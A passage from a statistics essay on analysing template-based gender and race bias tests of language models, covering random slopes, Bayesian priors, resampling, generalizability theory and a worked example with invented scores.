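Matuschek and colleagues used simulations to measure how much statistical power is lost by including unnecessary random slopes. In each dataset, 50 people responded to 20 items under two conditions, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds that did not vary across people or items. The random-intercept model detected the difference in 45.5% of datasets and the maximal model in 36.4%. When there was no difference, the false positive rates were 5.1% and 3.0%, so the maximal model was stricter than intended. According to Matuschek and colleagues, Barr and colleagues had obtained similar results but considered the loss of power negligible.

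Matuschek and colleagues then let the slopes vary and chose a model for each dataset, removing terms unless doing so made the fit significantly worse at the 20% level. When the standard deviation of the slopes was below about 40 milliseconds, the chosen models had more power than the maximal one. The chosen models' false positive rate was somewhat above 5%, but not much higher than the maximal model's rate at its worst.

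Simplifying a model by rule can also produce too many false positives. Frossard and Renaud turned the advice of Bates and colleagues into an algorithm and tested it on the same simulated data. For an interaction of all three factors, the false positive rate was between 19% and 50%, compared with 3% to 4% for the maximal model. This is probably because the algorithm removes the most complex slopes first, and a test of a complex interaction depends on those slopes. Frossard and Renaud prefer their own model, which keeps all the slopes but drops the correlations and uses one variance per factor or interaction. Its false positive rates were between 5% and 8% for the three effects they tabulate.

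Bates and colleagues also consider it essential that a model used to test an effect include a random slope for that effect, which is the point that matters most here. The two sides disagree mainly about correlations and about slopes for complicated interactions, and a comparison of two groups has few of either.

The argument about power is also weak for template tests, because they have so little sentence noise. In the simulation by Matuschek and colleagues, slopes of 40 milliseconds contributed about 60% as much as the noise to the variance of the estimate. In the invented test with 7,896 sentences, template slopes with a standard deviation of 0.11 contribute that much relative to the noise. BERT-large's gaps differed by at least 0.7 between direct and indirect templates in every trait group. An analyst would rarely have good reason to remove the template slope from such a test.

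### Bayesian models

A Bayesian model can keep the slopes and still produce an estimate. The analyst gives each standard deviation a weakly informative prior, a distribution that makes extreme values unlikely but rules out little else. The estimated standard deviation is then no longer exactly zero. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* reports that such models, fitted with Stan, failed to converge in 3% of the unbalanced datasets with continuous outcomes and in well under 1% of those with yes-or-no outcomes. The rates for lme4 were 14% and 82%. The two programs test for convergence differently, but Stan's estimates were also more accurate for yes-or-no outcomes. For continuous outcomes, the fixed effects were almost equally accurate.

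*DEPART* uses this approach with only seven language models. It estimates separate variances for languages, language models and their combinations with benchmarks, and gives each one a half-normal prior, which peaks at zero and falls off like the right half of a bell curve.

With six templates, the result depends noticeably on the prior. Suppose the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8 and sentence noise is negligible. A half-normal prior with a scale of 1 moves the most probable value of the standard deviation to 0.76, but a scale of 0.2 moves it to 0.52, which would make the interval for the bias score much narrower. A researcher should therefore choose the prior before seeing the scores and also report the result under at least one wider prior.

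### One gap per template

The simplest alternative is to calculate one gap per template, as Tamkin and colleagues did for each decision, and run a t-test on the gaps. This method cannot fail to converge, but with six templates, a 95% confidence interval again requires multiplying the standard error by 2.57.

When some templates have far more sentences than others, a random-effects meta-analysis is more suitable. It weights the gaps as a random-slope model does. But it has to estimate the variance between templates from the same few gaps, so the estimate can also be zero.

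A t-test on template gaps treats the target words as fixed, because every template uses the same words. The analyst can include both by arranging the gaps in a table with one row per template and one column per word. If s_T² is the variance of the row averages, s_W² the variance of the column averages and s_R² the variance left over in the cells, then

squared standard error = s_T²/T + s_W²/W − s_R²/(TW)

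The last term corrects for double-counting the noise in the cells, which the first two terms both include. In a balanced design, this formula gives the same standard error as a mixed-effects model with slopes for templates and words, provided that no variance is estimated as zero.

**Resampling whole templates.** A bootstrap draws templates at random with replacement, recalculates the bias score and repeats this thousands of times. The sentences from each template have to stay together. Havinga used this method for a question-answering test because questions from one template share its wording. For ratings that depended on both stakes and wordings, Havinga resampled both at once.

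The method works well with 70 decisions but poorly with six templates. With six, the spread of the resampled scores is too small by a factor of √(5/6), and the usual interval doesn't use the larger multiplier of the t distribution. Together, these two problems make the interval about 30% too narrow.

Randomly flipping the signs of the gaps avoids this problem, but six templates allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With five templates it is 0.063, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for nine trait groups requires a p-value below 0.0056, which is impossible with six templates.

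**Cluster-robust standard errors** let an analyst keep an ordinary regression and correct only its standard errors. The method adds up the errors within each template before squaring them, so errors in the same direction aren't treated as independent. In a balanced test, the basic version gives √(5/6) times the standard error calculated from the template gaps, the same underestimate as the bootstrap. Many programs can correct this, but the analyst still has to use the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Clustering by template alone also ignores the variation between words.

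**Small-sample degrees of freedom.** Mixed-effects models need the same adjustment. Havinga's intervals for the ratings of violence use a multiplier of 1.96, although there are only five stakes. If most of the uncertainty comes from the stakes, the multiplier should be 2.78, and 21 of the 24 intervals would exclude zero instead of 22. Satterthwaite's approximation makes this adjustment automatically, but it relies on the estimated variances. If the template variance is estimated as zero, the approximation bases the degrees of freedom on the number of sentences and gives a multiplier close to 1.96.

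### Six templates and seven words, step by step

The following order suits a balanced test with six templates, seven trait words and 94 pairs of gendered words. The scores are invented.

1. **Decide what varies and what doesn't.** Before looking at the scores, choose the population of templates and words. Enter deliberate differences, such as direct and indirect templates, as fixed effects. Code the groups as +½ and −½. This example has only one type of template.

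2. **Calculate the 42 gaps.** For each combination of template and trait word, subtract the average score for female words from the average for male words. Check for missing cells. If the outcome is yes or no, also check for templates in which the answer never changes.

3. **Average the rows and columns.** Both sets of averages have a mean of 0.70, which is the bias score.

| | Average gaps | Variance |
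|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.90, 1.30, 0.60, 0.40, 0.10, −0.10 | 0.58 |
| Trait words | 1.10, 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.078 |
| Left over in the cells | | 0.20 |

4. **Calculate the standard error.** The formula gives 0.58/6 + 0.078/7 − 0.20/42 = 0.103, and the square root is 0.32. If the gap also varies between pairs of gendered words with a standard deviation of 1, add 1/94, which raises the standard error to 0.34.

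5. **Use a multiplier for small samples.** Without the extra term for word pairs, Satterthwaite's approximation gives 5.6 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.49. The 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 1.50. As a rough check, 6 of the 64 sign patterns for the template gaps give an average at least as far from zero, so the p-value is 0.09.

6. **Fit the mixed-effects model and compare.** Start without correlations:

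   association score ~ gender + (gender || template) + (gender || trait word) + (gender || word pair)

In lme4, the double bar (`||`) reliably removes the correlations only if gender is coded as a number, not a category. The bias score should be 0.70, and the standard error should be close to the one from step 4. A large difference points to a singular fit, missing cells or a data error.

7. **If the fit fails, keep the slopes.** Rescale the variables, try another search algorithm and check whether a variance is zero. If the problem remains, report the interval from step 5 or fit a Bayesian model with two different priors.

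8. **Leave out one template at a time.** Without the template whose gap is 1.90, the bias score falls to 0.46. Without the one at −0.10, it rises to 0.86. These figures show readers how much a single sentence frame matters.

9. **Report the parts as well as the total.** Give the 42 gaps, the standard deviation of the gap between templates (here 0.74 after removing the noise) and the full model formula. The formula is necessary because labels can mislead. Frossard and Renaud cite a study that claimed to use the maximal model but had set the correlations to zero and left out most of the slopes.

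## Whether templates and words can stand for a population

A mixed-effects model treats six templates as draws from a larger set, even if nobody sampled them that way. Its margin of error is only as reliable as that assumption, which has two parts. The templates have to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any scores, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger gap from one template than from another. Someone also has to be able to describe the larger set; otherwise, it is unclear what the result applies to.

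Templates can be exchangeable even if their gaps differ widely, as long as the analyst couldn't have predicted which templates would have unusual gaps. The six templates in the trait study are not exchangeable as a group, because four of them contain the word "personality" by design, but they may well be exchangeable within each type. That is another reason to enter template type as a fixed effect.

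The templates also have to measure the same thing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires all versions of a prompt to share the same task, content, answer format and scoring. In one example, language models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with five prompt wordings. With four of them, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated accuracy. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers broke off too early. Counting those incomplete answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

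Messing reasonably excluded the fifth wording, which broke the rule on answer format. But an analyst can't tell from the scores alone whether a template is broken or reveals real variation. Analysts have to set the exclusion rule before they see the gaps, because dropping unusual templates afterward can make almost any bias look stable.

### Where templates and words come from

Researchers usually write templates themselves, take them from earlier papers or have a language model produce them. They rarely draw templates at random from a known list.

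Hand-written templates can vary less or more than the sentences people actually write. If researchers mostly think of short sentences in the present tense, their templates will be too similar, and the estimated slope variance will be too low. If they deliberately look for contrasting sentences, the estimate will be too high.

Reusing templates from an earlier study adds no new draws from the population of possible templates, and expanding them by machine adds fewer than the number of prompts suggests. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) started from 501 prompts in an earlier paper. For the health questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 24 ways of asking whether to see a doctor and combined these with 185 descriptions of symptoms. This produced 4,440 prompts, but a claim about other health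 questions still rests on 185 descriptions and 24 ways of asking.

A language model can generate templates that are closer to a true random sample. If an analyst sends it the same request many times, the templates it returns are independent draws from a distribution specified by the model and the request. The population is then the templates this model would write, which may differ a lot from the decisions that banks and landlords will ask a chat model to make.

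A test can also have an exact population for one factor and none for another. In one of the counting tests by Ball and colleagues, each list had 20 entries, all either "mango" or "peach", and the researchers drew 500 lists at random from the 2²⁰ possible ones. GPT-4 counted the mangoes correctly in 48.2% of them, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. When the researchers reworded the question, it was right 76.2% of the time. The margin accounted only for the sampling of lists, so it was far too small to cover changes in wording.

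Target words raise the opposite problem, because a list may contain nearly all the words there are. The trait groups in the trait study have 7 to 17 words each, and English may not have many more for the same trait. Survey statisticians handle this with a correction. If a study uses W of the N words in existence, the words contribute

(σ_c²/W) × (1 − W/N)

to the variance of the bias score. With 7 words out of 10, that is 30% of the usual amount, and with all 10 it is zero. The same holds for jobs that researchers select by a rule, such as the 20 occupations with the highest share of women. If the claim is about those 20, the list is the population, and the words are a fixed effect.

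lme4 doesn't make this correction, so its intervals are too wide when a list is nearly complete. The error is usually small. In the invented example with six templates and seven words, the correction would lower the standard error only from 0.35 to 0.34, since most of the uncertainty comes from the templates. And there is no complete list of templates, because people can put a person and a trait into the same sentence in endless ways.

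### Replies to Clark

In 1976, soon after Clark argued that experimenters should treat their words as a sample, the psychologists Wike and Church objected that the words aren't one. A random-effects test is valid for the population from which the items were randomly drawn, and an experimenter who picks 20 words for their length and familiarity hasn't drawn them randomly from any population. Treating them as a random sample anyway makes the test miss more real effects. On this view, it is better to treat the words as fixed, claim only what the data show, and repeat the experiment with other words.

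Researchers don't choose templates at random, but psychologists have the same problem with participants. They test whoever volunteers, often their own students, and still treat participants as a random effect because otherwise their conclusions would apply only to the people they tested.

The objection would also rule out p-values in a template test. An experiment on people that treats its words as fixed still has a sample of participants, but a template test has no participants. If its templates and words are fixed, the bias score is exact for those sentences and needs no margin of error, so researchers who take this position can't consistently report a p-value based on thousands of sentences. They can repeat the test with new templates, as proponents of the objection recommend. The random slope estimates, from a single study, how much the gap would change if they did.

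Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen made the narrower argument in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that the traditional test, which averages over the words and treats only the participants as random, is often correct. It is correct when the experimenter has matched the words in the two conditions, or has counterbalanced them so that every word appears in both conditions, but for different participants.

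Crossed template tests meet this requirement better than most experiments because each template is used with both groups. But the gap between the groups can still differ from template to template. *A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 2003) discusses this problem in counterbalanced experiments where only some items show the effect.

Whether such differences invalidate the traditional test depends on the null hypothesis. One strict null hypothesis is that a language model has no gender gap in any template. If that is true, the slope variance is zero, and a random-intercept model gives false positives at the intended 5% rate. In the invented example where the random-intercept model gave a significant result 75% of the time, the gaps averaged zero but varied widely. Those results were not false positives under the strict hypothesis, because the language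 model did treat men and women differently in most templates.

This defence is fair, but the conclusion it supports hardly needs a test. A language model almost never gives "he" and "she" exactly the same score, so a single sentence is enough to refute the strict hypothesis. A paper that reports a bias in favour of men makes a claim about the average gap and its direction, and the variation between templates matters for that claim.

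*The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post by Baguley on the blog Psychological Statistics, gives another reply to Raaijmakers and colleagues. Restricting the items to make them alike also restricts the conclusion to items of that kind. A researcher who uses only variants of "[person] is [trait]" may find nearly the same gap in all of them and get a narrow interval, but that interval applies only to sentences of that form. Baguley accepts treating items as fixed in some cases, such as when the researcher cares only about those items, or when the items vary as little as bars of one brand of chocolate.

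Both sides reject the common shortcut of running one test across participants and another across words, then accepting the result if both are significant. For template tests, the equivalent would be one test across templates and another across target words. Suppose the bias score is 0.70 and each test gives a standard error of 0.30. The score is 2.3 standard errors from zero in both tests, which is significant with enough templates and words. But the variances from the two sources add, so the combined standard error is √(0.30² + 0.30²) = 0.42, and the score is only 1.65 standard errors from zero.

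### How many factors should be random

Yarkoni (2022) argues in *The generalizability crisis* that Clark's reasoning should go much further. Psychologists usually treat people as random effects, but he points out that few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly want to generalize over those too.

Yarkoni calls a variable fixed if changing it would turn the study into a different one, and random if a replication could change it without altering the research question. By this definition, the templates and gendered words in a gender bias test are random, and the scoring method may be too. The language model is fixed in a paper about BERT but random in a paper about language models in general.

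In practice, the list of factors that could be treated as random has no natural end, and each one needs enough levels to estimate a variance. Yarkoni concedes that no two experiments are identical in any respect, so strictly speaking no factor is fixed, and treats the choice between fixed and random as a pragmatic one between two idealizations. A researcher who can't vary a factor can still narrow the claim. "BERT-large associates these traits with men in short sentences built on 'is'" is less interesting than a general claim about how BERT represents men and women, but two templates might come close to supporting it.

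*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a commentary on Yarkoni, argues that general conclusions come from a theory of what different cases have in common, not from varying more factors and collecting observations in more settings. It also argues that past observations are an especially poor guide in psychology, because people change their behaviour when their knowledge changes.

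The same could be true of language models, which developers keep retraining. The slope variance measures how much the gap differs between templates but doesn't explain why. If researchers found out why RoBERTa's associations switch from women to men when "is" becomes "was", they could predict the gap in templates nobody has tried and model part of the random variation as a fixed effect for tense. Few such explanations exist, so for now the slope variance is the best available measure of how far a new template could differ.

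### Declaring the conditions that count

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, offers a way to proceed when there is no existing population to sample from. The researcher defines a universe of admissible observations, the set of conditions they would accept as equally good, and then estimates how well a score from some of those conditions predicts the average over all of them.

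Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show how much reliability depends on which wordings and models are declared admissible. In the simulation, three language models rate how appropriate 120 language learners' written requests are, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each. Agreement between repeated runs of the same model and wording is about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. If other wordings and models also count as admissible, the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74. Averaging over all four wordings and three models, with one run each, raises it to 0.93, or to 0.98 if the claim is only about those three models.

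A declared universe can be too broad or too narrow. Kishore warns that paraphrases that change the criteria inflate the error, while near-identical ones hide it. Kishore recommends having two experts check six to ten wordings for equivalence before collecting any data.

Messing's paper also builds on generalizability theory. It treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because the aim is a result that applies to all the items and wordings the test might have used. It treats language models and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) as fixed. Researchers usually pick a model deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of models. Messing compares temperature to the dose of a drug.

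The results are a good reason to estimate these variances. In one application, three language models judged whether 141 answers from chat models were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. In another, language models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. With one judge, one wording and 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all three judges and five wordings only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, they contained it more often because they were wider.

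Messing's intervals, however, include the variance between judges even though judges are declared a fixed effect, so they account for judges outside the study. This makes them too wide for a claim about the three judges only. In simulations of that case, they contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

Messing's model has no variable for demographic group, so its small shares of variance for wording describe average scores, not gaps between groups. Wording could still have a large effect on the gaps measured in bias tests. To apply the method to bias, an analyst would first calculate the gap for each combination of item and wording, then divide up the variance of the gaps.

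The audits of chat models by Gan and colleagues, in which spreading 200 answers over more kinds of prompt reduced the error, also declare a universe. The full design produced 641,600 responses from 401 templates, and the declared universe was the 360 templates with comparable answers, 20 for each of 18 conditions. To find out whether an auditor has to spread the answers evenly or can pick them at random, the researchers simulated 10,000 small audits of each kind and compared them with the average over the whole universe:

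| How the audit picks its 200 responses | Average error, in points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| At random from all templates and statements | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Spread evenly over the 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

An audit with one template covers every statement, so nearly all of its error comes from the choice of template. In the other two rows, dividing the responses carefully among the conditions was hardly better than picking them at random, so an auditor planning a study mainly needs to cover a wide range of conditions.

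Random selection from a declared list also makes the selected templates exchangeable by construction, unlike a handful of hand-picked sentences. But it guarantees a good estimate only for that list. Gan and colleagues chose the 18 conditions themselves, rather than drawing them from records of how people use chat models, and weighted them equally. Fifteen of the 18 give the model a perspective, a role (such as military expert) or a tone. If most people simply ask a question, those conditions have far too much influence on the average.

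### The cue that signals the group

A bias test also has to signal which group a person belongs to, and most tests use a single kind of signal. Tonneau and colleagues compared four, in prompts where a user asks for advice about health, salary or the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They signalled race in these ways:

- **Names.** A note before the question gives the user's first name. There were three lists of 200 names each, with little overlap.
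- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano rewrote the question in African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the results.
- **Dialogue history.** An earlier conversation between a chatbot and a Black or White American comes before the question.
- **Explicit descriptors.** A note states the user's race or gender, as in "User is a Black male".

With 14.8 million prompts and three language models (GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B), the sampling error from individual prompts should be tiny.

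The researchers first measured how each cue changed a model's answers compared with no cue, and correlated these changes across questions. The three lists of names had correlations of about 0.99 with each other, but Black names and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99. Most of the change probably came from adding a name at all, which affects both groups equally and cancels out of the gap between them. The agreement between lists is therefore weak evidence that one list can stand in for another when measuring racial gaps. Across all the cues, answers for different races with the same cue had a correlation of about 0.98, compared with 0.66 for the same race with different cues.

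The gaps between groups are better evidence, and they depended heavily on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of language model and type of advice, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight of nine. An audit with a single cue would have given a different direction from most of the cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. If the intervals come from resampling individual prompts rather than whole symptom descriptions or legal scenarios, they are too narrow, and some of the reversals may be less certain than they look.

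The dialect gap also measures something different from the gap between two names. The dialect test compares a rewritten question with the original in standard English, so its gap includes any effect of the rewriting. OLMo 2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. Such changes still matter to people who write in this dialect.

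For this reason, the kind of cue should be a fixed effect. Anyone could have predicted that rewriting a whole question would do more than adding a name, so the four kinds aren't exchangeable, and four levels would be too few to estimate a variance anyway. If every template occurs with every kind of cue, the model is

answer ~ race * cue + (race * cue | template)

which estimates a separate racial gap for each cue and lets it vary by template. Individual names are a better candidate for a random effect. Like "father", a name occurs on one side only, so it needs a random intercept and has no slope. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across them, and not a single pooled figure.

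### Flaws that all the templates share

Random effects measure how much the templates differ, so they can't detect an error that all the templates share. As with the flawed prompts that Christian and Mazor found, adding more templates of the same kind narrows the interval but leaves the shared error in place. Suppose a flaw adds 0.30 to the gap in every template, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.8 between templates, and there is no other source of error. With six templates, the 95% interval extends about 0.84 on each side of the estimate and contains the true gap nearly 90% of the time. With 47 templates, it extends only 0.23 and contains the true gap about 30% of the time, even though the estimate is closer to the true gap on average.

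Kishore built a flaw of this kind into the simulated ratings. All three language models scored longer requests higher, by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length, while the human raters did not. Neither the reliability figures nor the agreement with human raters revealed the flaw. It even raised the reliability figures, because a preference shared by all the models and wordings looks like real differences between the requests. The flaw showed up only in a direct test of whether the difference between the machine and human scores depended on length.

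Incomplete coverage has the same effect. In Messing's example, a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate speech would give a precise estimate of an incomplete quantity. The main trait study used only positive traits, and most of RoBERTa-large's measured bias disappeared when Shrestha and colleagues added negative ones. A random slope for trait words couldn't have revealed this, because every word in the original sample was positive.

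There are no human ratings to check association scores against, so a shared flaw in the templates or words can be detected only if some of them don't have it. A researcher who suspects that the present tense or the word "is" affects the gap has to write some templates without it and include the difference as a fixed effect.
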